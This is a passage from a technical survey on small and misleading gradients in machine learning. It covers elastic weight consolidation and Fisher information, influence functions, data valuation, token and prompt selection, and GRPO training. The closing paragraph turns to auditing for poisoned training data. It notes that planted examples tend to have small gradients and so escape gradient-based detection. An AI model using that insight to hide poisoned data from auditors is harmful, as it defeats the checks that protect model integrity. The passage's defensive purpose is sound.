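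Using several checkpoints brought no clear benefit on FTRACE, where the best single checkpoint did about as well as all three together. It helped TRAK more on CIFAR-10, where 100 checkpoints from only five training runs gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.329, close to the 0.355 from 100 separate runs. That experiment shows that checkpoints can replace some training runs, but it did not cover examples the model had known from the start.

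Restricting queries to facts learned in the analysed period is useful for a fair benchmark, but less so for investigating a particular answer, because the investigator cannot choose when the model learned it. Which facts qualify depends on how the researcher defines learning. Requiring the correct answer's initial probability to be below a limit, such as 0.01, would exclude partly known facts more reliably than checking whether the answer was among the top guesses.

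All three remedies need saved training states, and outsiders often have only the finished model. Even a developer who has kept every checkpoint would need a lot of storage, since TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes for one checkpoint, or 261 for three. One way to reduce this would be to use BM25 to find a few thousand passages that mention the fact, then compute gradients for only those passages at many checkpoints. This would miss indirect sources like the passage about Gerlaw City, but it could show which of the passages stating the fact had the most effect while the model was learning it.

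## Fisher information and the importance of parameters for learned tasks

Squared gradients can help a network keep what it has learned. When a network trains on a new task, it often loses its ability to do an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent this, usually without keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which works like a set of springs. Each parameter $\theta_i$ has a spring that pulls it back towards its value after the old task, $\theta_i^s$. Training on the new task then minimises

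$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^s)^2$$

The stiffness $F_i$ is the parameter's Fisher information on the old task, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on that parameter. The constant $\lambda$ multiplies the stiffness of every spring.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that were important for an old task. It estimates each parameter's importance with the Fisher information, which it computes from squared gradients just after the network has finished learning that task. By then the network predicts most of the old training examples confidently, so their gradients are close to zero and the penalty may be too weak.

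### Labels from the model and labels from the data

The Fisher information uses the labels that the model itself would give. For each old input, it squares the gradient for every possible label and weights the result by the model's probability $q_k$ for that label:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{\partial \log q_k}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The empirical Fisher squares only the gradient for the true label $t$:

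$$\tilde F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left(\frac{\partial \log q_t}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model gives the correct label probability $p$ in a two-class prediction. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the margin then has size $1-p$ for the correct label and $p$ for the wrong one. The Fisher information averages the squared slopes over both labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it contains the factor $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label, so it contains $(1-p)^2$. When $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the first factor falls from 0.0099 to about 0.0001, and the second falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001.

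When a binary classifier assigns probability $p=0.99$ to the correct label, the Fisher information with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)=0.0099$, and the wrong label contributes 0.0098 of this. The model gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.01, but the gradient for that label would be large. The empirical Fisher leaves out this contribution because it uses only the gradient for the observed label, which here is the correct one.

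The empirical Fisher agrees with the version that uses the model's own labels if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model makes many predictions with a probability of 0.99 and about 1% of them are wrong. The average squared slope with the true labels is then $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.98 = 0.0099$, the same as with the model's own labels. But a large network can learn nearly all its training labels, including the ones it would otherwise have got wrong, and the average with the true labels then falls to 0.0001. So a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee that the two versions agree, though this is a common defence of the empirical Fisher.

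*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that, in general, the Fisher information and the empirical Fisher agree near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its size, which is unlikely for large networks. The contrast is even greater in squared-error regression, because the Fisher information doesn't contain the residual, while the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the residual does.

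### How implementations differ

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain in detail how they computed the Fisher information, and other researchers have filled the gap in different ways. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The table shows the average accuracy over 30 runs, with the best $\lambda$ for each method:

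| Computation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Every label, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| True label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| True label, gradients combined by batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No protection | 69.5% | 627 s |

The standard errors of the first five accuracies are about 0.7 points, so the evidence that the exact calculation does better is suggestive but not conclusive. The exact calculation takes little computation, though, and van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

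Drawing one label per example gives the right Fisher information on average, but it is a poor estimate for confident predictions. With 128 old examples at $p=0.9999$, the chance of drawing even one wrong label is only about 1.3%, and otherwise the result is exactly the empirical Fisher.

The batched version squares the combined gradient of a whole batch, so gradients with opposite signs cancel before the squaring. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it, so it is probably the most common version in continual learning research. On an easier set of tasks, it matched the accuracy of the exact version but needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger. Anyone who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different version may therefore get almost no protection.

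### Correct curvature, wrong distance

A defender of EWC could say that a confident example's Fisher information ought to be small. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the exact second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, and the loss really is almost flat there. The table tests this for a prediction with $p=0.9999$, whose margin is 9.21. It shows how much the loss rises beyond what the gradient alone predicts:

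| Fall in margin | True extra rise in loss | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000000005 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.000000005 |
| 9.21 | 0.69 | 0.004 | 0.0000004 |

The defence holds for the Fisher information if the change is small, but not for the empirical Fisher, which underestimates the curvature by a factor of ten thousand even for the smallest change in the table.

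A weak EWC penalty also makes a large change more likely. Suppose the new task pushes this example's margin down with a constant slope of 0.1. If the old example were still in the training data, its loss would stop the fall at a margin of 2.2, where $1-p = 0.1$. With the Fisher information and $\lambda=1$, the EWC penalty would let the margin fall by 1,000. Stopping it at 2.2 would require a $\lambda$ of about 140 with the Fisher information and 1.4 million with the empirical Fisher.

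An experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues supports this criticism. They trained a network to play the video game Breakout, then added random noise to its parameters. Noise concentrated on parameters with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the measure was informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the measure, did as much harm as noise concentrated on the low-information parameters. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant. Some of the error may have come from ignoring interactions between parameters.

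Raising $\lambda$ can make up for a weak EWC penalty only if every example's contribution to the penalty has shrunk by the same factor. For example, an old task might have 99 examples at $p=0.999$ and one at $p=0.2$, all equally sensitive to the parameters. The 99 confident examples supply 38% of the total Fisher information but only 0.015% of the empirical Fisher. No value of $\lambda$ changes those shares, so an EWC penalty based on the empirical Fisher would mostly protect the parameters that affect the one example the network got wrong.

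### Measuring sensitivity without the loss

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures how much the network's output changes with each parameter, partly to avoid the near-zero gradients of a loss at its minimum. The method, MAS, takes the gradient of the squared length of the output vector and averages its absolute value over examples. It needs no labels, so it can also use data from wherever the network is running.

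Whether MAS avoids vanishing gradients depends on whether it uses the model's probabilities or its logits as the output. Benzing (2020) points out in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that the original description suggests the probabilities, while the published code appears to use the logits. Probabilities barely change when the model is confident, so their gradients still shrink in proportion to $1-p$. Using logits avoids this, but MAS then treats a logit of −10 as just as important as one of +10. Changing a very negative logit has almost no effect on the prediction, so MAS protects weights that the old task hardly needs.

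Synaptic intelligence instead records importance during training, by adding up how much each parameter contributed to the fall in the loss. However, Benzing found that noise from small batches made up most of the sum. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on a series of image tasks from 74.4% to 72.5%, and keeping only the noise gave 75.1%. The noise made the score nearly proportional to the square root of the optimizer's running average of squared gradients at the end of training. The method therefore worked for a different reason from the one that motivated it, and it still depends on gradients measured late in training.

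*Fishers for Free* (2025) replaced the Fisher information in EWC with that running average and got slightly better results in three sets of experiments, without extra computation.

### Logit reversal

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) analyses the weights of the last layer. In standard implementations, the importance of the weights for output $k$ is the average of $(q_k-y_k)^2$ times the squared features. When the model is confident and correct, this importance is close to zero for every output, including the correct one.

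The proposed remedy, logit reversal, multiplies all the logits by −1 before the softmax, then squares the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true label. The most probable output becomes the least probable, so a confident correct prediction produces a large gradient, as a serious mistake normally would. The reversal is used only to measure importance and doesn't change the network's predictions.

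For two classes, reversing the logits gives the same squared gradient as computing the loss with the wrong label. Both contain the factor $p^2$, which is 0.98 at $p=0.99$. The Fisher information also contains $p^2$, but multiplied by $1-p$, the probability of the wrong label. Logit reversal omits that probability, so it no longer estimates the Fisher information, and EWC's justification for using the result as a measure of curvature no longer applies.

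With more than two classes, the reversal has an odd side effect. In the Paris example, the logits were 6 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "a". After reversal, the squared residuals are 0.996, 0.07 and 0.53, so the weights for the implausible "a" get more protection than those for the plausible "Lyon". The importance scores that Liu and Chang measured on CIFAR-100 images of one class, class 2, show the same pattern:

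| Weights for | EWC | MAS | Logit reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.003 | 14.44 | 5.30 |
| Class 1 | 0.013 | 8.53 | 6.55 |
| Class 2 (correct) | 0.219 | 25.48 | 41.38 |
| Class 3 | 0.136 | 10.26 | 2.51 |
| Class 4 | 0.018 | 18.08 | 11.12 |

Logit reversal singles out the correct class much more clearly than MAS does. But among the wrong classes, it gives the least importance to class 3, the main rival according to the EWC scores. If one logit were far more negative than the rest, its weights would get nearly as much protection as those of the correct class. Liu and Chang criticise MAS for the same fault, but they consider this case rare.

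### How much logit reversal helps

Liu and Chang trained image classifiers from scratch on a sequence of new classes, then tested them on all the classes at once. The table shows final accuracy on ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes:

| Order of training | EWC | MAS | Logit reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes, then ten increments of 5 | 5.76% | 13.72% | 58.94% |
| Ten equal tasks of 10 classes | 10.60% | 24.36% | 35.02% |

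They also trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text, including NLVR2, in which the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Forgetting on NLVR2, measured as the share of the original improvement that later training undid, was 90.66% with EWC and 27.48% with logit reversal. Accuracy was about 73% when the model first learned the task, and later training reduced it to 52.1% with EWC and 66.5% with logit reversal. The model learned the later tasks equally well with either method.

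These are large gains, but EWC was a very weak baseline. A classifier that remembered only its last 5 or 10 classes could score at most 5% or 10%, respectively, on ImageNet-Subset. EWC barely exceeded those figures, so its penalty had almost no effect. A larger $\lambda$ might have helped, since the importance of the correct class in the CIFAR-100 measurement was almost 190 times smaller for EWC than for logit reversal. Liu and Chang report how accuracy varies with $\lambda$ for their own method but not for EWC.

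Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of 200 classes, EWC did slightly better than logit reversal, with 59.8% against 56.9%. The best $\lambda$ was about 100 times larger for EWC. The two methods tied on a series of language tasks. On image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, logit reversal scored 30.8% and EWC 9.5%, so EWC can still do much worse even when $\lambda$ is tuned.

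Wiest also proposes a different correction, which divides each example's squared gradient by the squared length of its residual:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{g_{j,i}^2}{\lVert r_j\rVert^2+\tau}$$

Here $g_{j,i}$ is the gradient of example $j$ for parameter $i$, and $r_j$ is the example's residual. Confident examples then count about as much as uncertain ones, and the formula still includes the network's sensitivity to each parameter. The damping constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero, but it also makes an example's contribution vanish again once its squared residual falls well below $\tau$.

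To test how much a few badly fitted examples can distort the measure, Wiest trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped examples made up 78% of the total empirical Fisher, but only 5% after the correction.

A stricter comparison on ImageNet-R rescaled every method's importances to the same average, so that only their relative sizes differed, and chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data. The correction reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the empirical Fisher, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.9 to 3.1 points. The Fisher information with one sampled label per example reached 64.8%, and MAS only 46.0%. All these methods except MAS did best with the largest $\lambda$ tested, so an even larger $\lambda$ might have changed the results. On the language tasks, EWC did no better than training without protection, so that comparison provides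 little evidence about how to weight the examples.

The relative weighting of examples therefore seems to matter, but only by a couple of points in this test, compared with 53 points in Liu and Chang's largest result. The settings differ, since Wiest started from a pretrained network and trained only small added matrices. Still, much of the larger gain probably came from making the penalty on parameter changes strong enough to work at all.

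### The empirical Fisher in influence functions

Influence functions divide by the curvature instead of multiplying by it, so an underestimate has the opposite effect and makes scores too large. Some attribution methods use the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian because it needs only the training gradients that they already compute. The earlier one-parameter model, with its weight-decay curvature of 0.001, shows what this does to the predicted fall in the margin when one example is deleted:

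| Identical copies in the data | True fall | Using the Hessian | Using the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.84 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

For the single example, the empirical Fisher gives the better answer by accident, because it omits nearly all of the example's own curvature, which the correct formula for deletion removes anyway. With ten copies, it also omits the curvature of the other nine, and so overestimates the effect of deleting one copy by a factor of eight.

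The ten predictions of 0.72 add up to almost the whole margin of 7.23. In effect, the score has become a representer value, which measures how much each example contributes to the prediction. An analyst may want that, but it doesn't estimate the leave-one-out effect.

Without weight decay or damping, the prediction for an isolated example would be $(1-p)/(1-p)^2 = 1/(1-p)$, or 10,000 at $p=0.9999$. Kunstner and colleagues describe the same inverse scaling in optimization, where dividing by the empirical Fisher makes steps larger as gradients get smaller. With strong damping, the scores approach plain dot products, and those of confident examples are close to zero. Rankings that change greatly with the damping constant may be a sign of this problem.

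The safest choice is to compute the Fisher information from the model's own probabilities, using every label when possible and several sampled labels when the vocabulary is too large. Documentation may not make clear which version a library uses, because many programs call both versions "Fisher".

Substituting the empirical Fisher for the true one is probably less harmful for a language model that has seen most of its training text only once. Such a model can't have memorised most of the tokens, so when it predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the actual token should be different about 1% of the time. The large gradients from these errors keep the empirical Fisher close to the true one. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset lets the model memorise the examples, and the errors become too rare to have this effect.

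## Data valuation, data selection and curricula

A near-zero gradient is a good indication that the model would learn little from an example now, which is useful when choosing the next training batch. It is a poor measure of how much the example has already contributed, which is what matters when dividing payment among the owners of the data.

### Two copies of one example

The one-parameter model from earlier has a margin of 0 with no training data, 5.25 after training on one example and 5.83 after training on two identical copies. Deleting either copy lowers the margin by 0.59, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to only a fifth of the margin.

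The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what an example adds over all the orders in which the examples could arrive. Here the first copy to arrive adds 5.25 and the second adds 0.59. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (5.25 + 0.59)/2 = 2.92. For $N$ examples and a measure of performance $U$, the formula is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big],$$

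where $S$ runs over the sets of $k-1$ other examples. The values always add up to the total improvement. The gap between the two measures is much wider if $U$ is the reduction in loss:

| Performance measured by | Leave-one-out effect of each copy | Shapley value of each copy | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.59 | 2.92 | 5.83 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.0023 | 0.345 | 0.690 |

The final gradient of each copy has size 0.0029, so it roughly indicates the leave-one-out effect on the loss but understates the Shapley value by a factor of more than 100. An analyst removing redundant data should use the leave-one-out effect and recalculate it after each deletion. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit.

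Exact Shapley values require a training run for every subset of the data, which is about a million runs for 20 examples. They also describe the training procedure on average, not the particular model an analyst wants to explain.

### Adding up credit during training

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by dividing the credit for each training step among the examples in its batch. The division is based on how much the loss on a query would have changed if the step had used only some of those examples. If the steps are small, each example's share is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient with the query's. Adding up an example's shares over the whole run gives its TracIn score, calculated at every step instead of at a few checkpoints.

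The method credits an example while the model is still learning it. In the one-parameter model with a single example, training lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.005. About 85% of that fall occurs before the probability reaches 0.9, and 99% before it reaches 0.99. Later gradients are tiny, but the sum already includes the larger, earlier ones.

The credit an example gets depends on the order of training. Suppose a run trains on one of two identical copies of an example until the predicted probability reaches 0.9, then switches to the other. The first copy gets a credit of about 0.59 and the second about 0.10, whereas the Shapley value from retraining is 0.345 for each. The unequal credit accurately describes that run, but it would be a poor basis for paying two people who supplied the same text.

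A more accurate version subtracts a second-order term from each step's credit:

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_t)^\top H_q \sum_{j\in B_t}\nabla_\theta L(z_j;\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $B_t$ are the learning rate, parameters and batch at step $t$, and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The term grows when a batch contains many similar examples, so it lowers the credit of each. It doesn't equalise credit between copies in different batches.

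The method needs only dot products between gradients, so it avoids storing a gradient for every example, which would be far too slow. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $b$ at its output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is $(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2)$, and ordinary backpropagation already computes all four vectors. The first-order version takes about as long as normal training, and the second-order version about twice as long. The analyst has to choose the queries before training starts, or save checkpoints and accept a rougher estimate.

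Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on a small GPT-2 model trained on the Pile, a large text collection. When the query was mathematical text, general web pages received positive credit in the first few steps, then negative credit, and finally almost none. They suggest that the model learns basic language from such pages early on. Gradients from the finished model would not reflect that contribution.

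About 16% of the training passages had negative values. When the model was retrained without them, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions, which use only the final model, worked slightly less well. These results support the negative scores, but they do not test the credit given to well-learned examples, because the filter kept every passage with a positive score, however small.

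The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) replaces the training example's gradient with its update direction under Adam and keeps the sum over steps.

### Gradient length as a measure of importance

Data selection methods such as LESS and CompassPlay compare gradient directions. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) instead uses gradient length to decide which images a classifier doesn't need. Its GraNd score is the length of an example's loss gradient at a chosen point in training, averaged over several training runs. Its EL2N score is the average length of the residual alone, which takes much less computation.

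The argument for GraNd concerns a single training step. Leaving an example out of the step changes how fast any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the omitted gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has a small effect in that step, but a long gradient does not guarantee a large effect, because it may cancel against others.

The scores worked well after a few passes through the data. Paul and colleagues averaged them over ten runs, removed the lowest-scoring images and trained new networks on the rest. They could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of the harder CIFAR-100 while losing at most about one percentage point. Scores from a single run were less useful.

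Scoring examples early in training has an advantage over scoring them with the finished model. By the end of training, a redundant image and a memorised one may both have near-zero gradients, but early on the network should still be wrong about an image that no other image helps it to learn. This explanation must be incomplete, however, because the scores did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values on CIFAR-100.

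The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked at initialization, before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that it did no better there than choosing images at random. In a classifier with no hidden layers, the gradient's length is

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert = \lVert q-y\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the input. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every residual has a length of about 0.95 and the ranking depends almost entirely on the size of the input. Kirsch found the same strong correlation with input size in real image networks.

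A bug in Flax, the software library that loaded the checkpoints, caused the original result. The code treated a request for step 0 as if no step had been given and returned the latest checkpoint, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and Kirsch did reproduce the results for scores computed later in training.

Anyone using these scores should compute them after some training, average several runs, and avoid keeping only the highest-scoring examples. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they randomised 10% of the labels. Very heavy pruning sharply reduced accuracy, perhaps because it removed whole groups of ordinary images.

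### Choosing tokens with a reference model

A single web page can contain tokens the model predicts perfectly, tokens it could learn and tokens nobody could predict. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, followed the losses of about 320,000 tokens while they trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They fitted a straight line to each token's loss and sorted the tokens into four classes:

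| Loss during training | Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rising | Rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Low throughout | Changed by 0.2 or less and ended at or below average | 51% |
| High throughout | Changed by 0.2 or less and ended above average | 11% |

Lin and colleagues describe 51% of tokens as already learned. The criterion is loose, since a token with a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.2 and would count as learned if the average loss were higher than that. The share of tokens with near-zero gradients was probably smaller than 51%.

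To choose tokens for training, they first trained a reference model on high-quality text, then calculated each token's excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's. These invented figures show what the subtraction does:

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unpredictable | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
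| Learnable | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Ranking tokens by gradient length would probably put the unpredictable token first, while ranking them by excess loss puts the learnable token first. A mastered token can't have a large excess loss, because excess loss can't exceed the current model's loss, which is small for that token.

TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics and science tests after training on only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 66.2% when trained on the top 70% of tokens, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training.

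Skipping mastered tokens probably explains little of this gain. If their gradients are close to zero, removing them hardly changes the direction of an update. The reference model had learned from half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, so it steered training towards similar text. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web text and dropped the tokens it predicted least well, rather than mastered tokens. The average score on six tests rose only from 21.5% to at most 24.8%.

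In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training data runs out and a model sees the same text many times. They repeated a set of 100 million mathematics tokens up to 180 times. Accuracy peaked after about 50 repetitions and then fell sharply. Validation loss stayed near zero for the half of the tokens that were most predictable to the original model. For the least predictable quarter, it fell at first and then rose. The harm from repetition therefore appeared in the uncertain tokens, and an average loss dominated by easy tokens could hide it.

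One remedy hides some of the predictable tokens from the model's input by replacing them with an average embedding. It delayed the decline and worked better than standard methods such as weight decay. Because it also changes the context the model uses to predict the other tokens, this result doesn't show that a developer can safely leave predictable tokens out of the loss.

Training on too few tokens can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) varied the share of tokens excluded while fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model solved 46.3% of problems on the first attempt with no tokens excluded, 45.7% with 20% excluded and 35.0% with 40% excluded.

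### Reinforcement learning and the sampled token

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from a reward for each. There may be no correct token to imitate. Instead, training raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the answer's advantage $A$, which measures how much better the answer was than expected. If the model sampled token $a$, the softmax formula gives

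$$\frac{\partial\,(A\log q_a)}{\partial z_k} = A\,(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-q_k),$$

where the bracket is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. With $p = q_a$, the gradient for the sampled token's own logit is $A(1-p)$.

The factor $1-p$ appears in the gradient whether the answer was good or bad. If the model samples a wrong step to which it gave probability 0.999, and the advantage is −1, the gradient for that step's logit has size 0.001. On the rare occasions when it samples the right step, the gradient would be almost a thousand times larger. With two possible tokens and advantages $A_1$ and $A_2$, the average gradient for the first token's logit is $p(1-p)(A_1-A_2)$, so the model learns slowly when it is nearly certain of either token.

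Training can also increase the number of tokens that the model predicts confidently. Petrenko and colleagues show that entropy falls when advantages tend to be positive for tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

### When every answer gets the same reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If the rewards of $G$ answers are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

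$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

When the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Software then sets the advantages to zero, so the reward produces no gradient, even for uncertain tokens.

The signal disappears abruptly once every answer in a group is correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −3.87 and each correct one has 0.26. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model that solves a prompt with probability $s$ gets all $G$ answers in a group correct with probability $s^G$. With 16 answers, that is 19% at $s=0.9$ and 85% at $s=0.99$, so the advantages can all be zero on a prompt the model hasn't mastered.

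Some versions of GRPO penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, and this penalty still has a gradient when the advantages are zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems, so the updates mainly limited how far the model moved.

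### Filtering these prompts or learning from them

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters out prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The paper argues that the share of all-correct prompts grows during training, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes the combined gradient smaller and noisier.

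Adding this filter raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the system's changes, but the filter was added last and might have helped less without the others. The filter also requires the model to generate extra answers that the system then discards. *Act Only When It Pays* reduces this waste by predicting which prompts to skip, which is possible because prompts that were uninformative in one pass through the data tend to remain so in the next few. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects prompts before the model generates any answers.

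The opposite view is that these groups still contain information, such as the fact that every answer in an all-correct group was right, even with no wrong answer to compare them with. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) proposes RL-ZVP, which directly rewards all-correct groups and penalises all-wrong ones. The size of the reward or penalty on each token depends on the token's entropy. RL-ZVP keeps the ordinary GRPO formula for groups with mixed results.

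RL-ZVP improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.61 percentage points in tests on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. It also beat methods that filter the prompts out. But *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points when it added RL-ZVP to a GRPO system for two small Qwen3.5 models. That paper proposes a competing method and may not have tuned RL-ZVP as carefully. Its GRPO system also replayed earlier prompts, which may have left less room for improvement.

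Some papers take intermediate approaches. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling according to each prompt's history, so that some prompts that had stopped producing mixed results do so again. *EchoRL* searches for useful material in sets of answers that are all correct. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with few or no correct answers, and reports that this particularly helps models trained from scratch.

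Filtering seems the safer default, because rewarding answers that the model already gets right can reduce its entropy further, and the large gains from RL-ZVP have not carried over to the other system. By contrast, the model still has something to learn from all-wrong groups, though a penalty can discourage the answers it tried but can't supply a correct one.

### Large gradients from unpredictable text

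A large gradient can be as misleading as a small one. Suppose ten continuations of a sentence are equally likely, and the model has learned this perfectly, giving each a probability of 0.1. The residual then has a length of 0.95 whichever continuation appears in the text, the same as for an untrained classifier with ten classes. An EL2N score would therefore be equally high for a context with nothing left to learn and for one the model has never seen.

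Once the model has learned the correct probabilities, the gradients for the ten continuations average to exactly zero. Before that, their average gives a direction in which the model can improve. A single occurrence isn't enough to tell these two cases apart, and text rarely repeats a long context often enough for an analyst to take an average.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* works out how this noise affects learning in a simplified model with $k$ equally likely next tokens. Random sampling of the next token keeps pushing the model away from the correct probabilities, and the resulting extra loss settles at

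$$\frac{k-1}{4k}$$

in the model's units. This is zero when only one continuation is possible, 0.125 for two and close to 0.25 for many. Ambiguous contexts also take longer to learn, because each continuation appears less often.

An experiment with small transformers supports the analysis. The researchers built artificial text from the word sequences in a collection of children's stories, so they knew the true probability of every next word. Training on the full probabilities instead of sampled words improved predictions for ambiguous contexts and hardly changed them for predictable ones. On real text, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 13-billion-parameter one disagreed more about ambiguous contexts than about predictable ones that were similarly common.

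Ambiguous text is learnable, but only slowly and from many examples. A curriculum that favours large gradients would devote much of training to such text. Excess loss, the model's loss minus a reference model's loss, is a better guide because the reference model's loss is also high on ambiguous text, which keeps the difference small. This requires a reference model good enough to predict what can be predicted.

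### Forgetting what the model no longer practises

As in the earlier continual learning case, keeping a mastered example in the training data limits forgetting, because the example's gradient grows again once its margin starts to fall. If a developer removes the example, nothing stops the decline unless similar examples remain.

In *Rho-1*, Lin and colleagues measured this risk. During 4 billion tokens of training, they tracked the loss on the tokens that their method left out. It rose significantly, while the loss on the selected tokens fell further than in ordinary training. The omitted tokens included unpredictable ones as well as mastered ones, so not all of the rise can be attributed to forgetting mastered material. Scores on mathematics tests improved at the same time, and they had seen no harmful effects, but they suggest that keeping some ordinary training on text and code may prevent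 overfitting.

Experiments on images seem more reassuring. Paul and colleagues describe earlier work by Toneva and colleagues, who counted how often a network went from classifying a training image correctly to getting it wrong. This rarely or never happened for many images, and new networks trained without those images reached the same test accuracy. But the new networks trained from the start on a fixed set that still covered every class, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model masters a skill and then trains for a long time on something else.

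The danger also depends on how often the developer checks for forgetting. In *Rho-1*, a forgotten token's loss rises while the reference model's stays the same, so its excess loss grows and the method may select it again. DAPO also detects forgetting if it samples a prompt again and the model now gives some wrong answers. A method that scores the data once and discards what it doesn't select has no such safeguard. Developers can add one by keeping a sample of mastered examples out of training and regularly measuring the model's loss on them.

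## Finding poisoned and harmful training data

An auditor can use attribution to look for training examples that damage a model, such as mislabelled examples, examples planted by an attacker, or ordinary-looking data that causes harmful behaviour. Large loss gradients help reveal mislabelled examples, because a model usually predicts the wrong labels badly. They are a poor guide to planted examples, because a model often learns those quickly and then predicts them with near certainty, which makes their gradients small.

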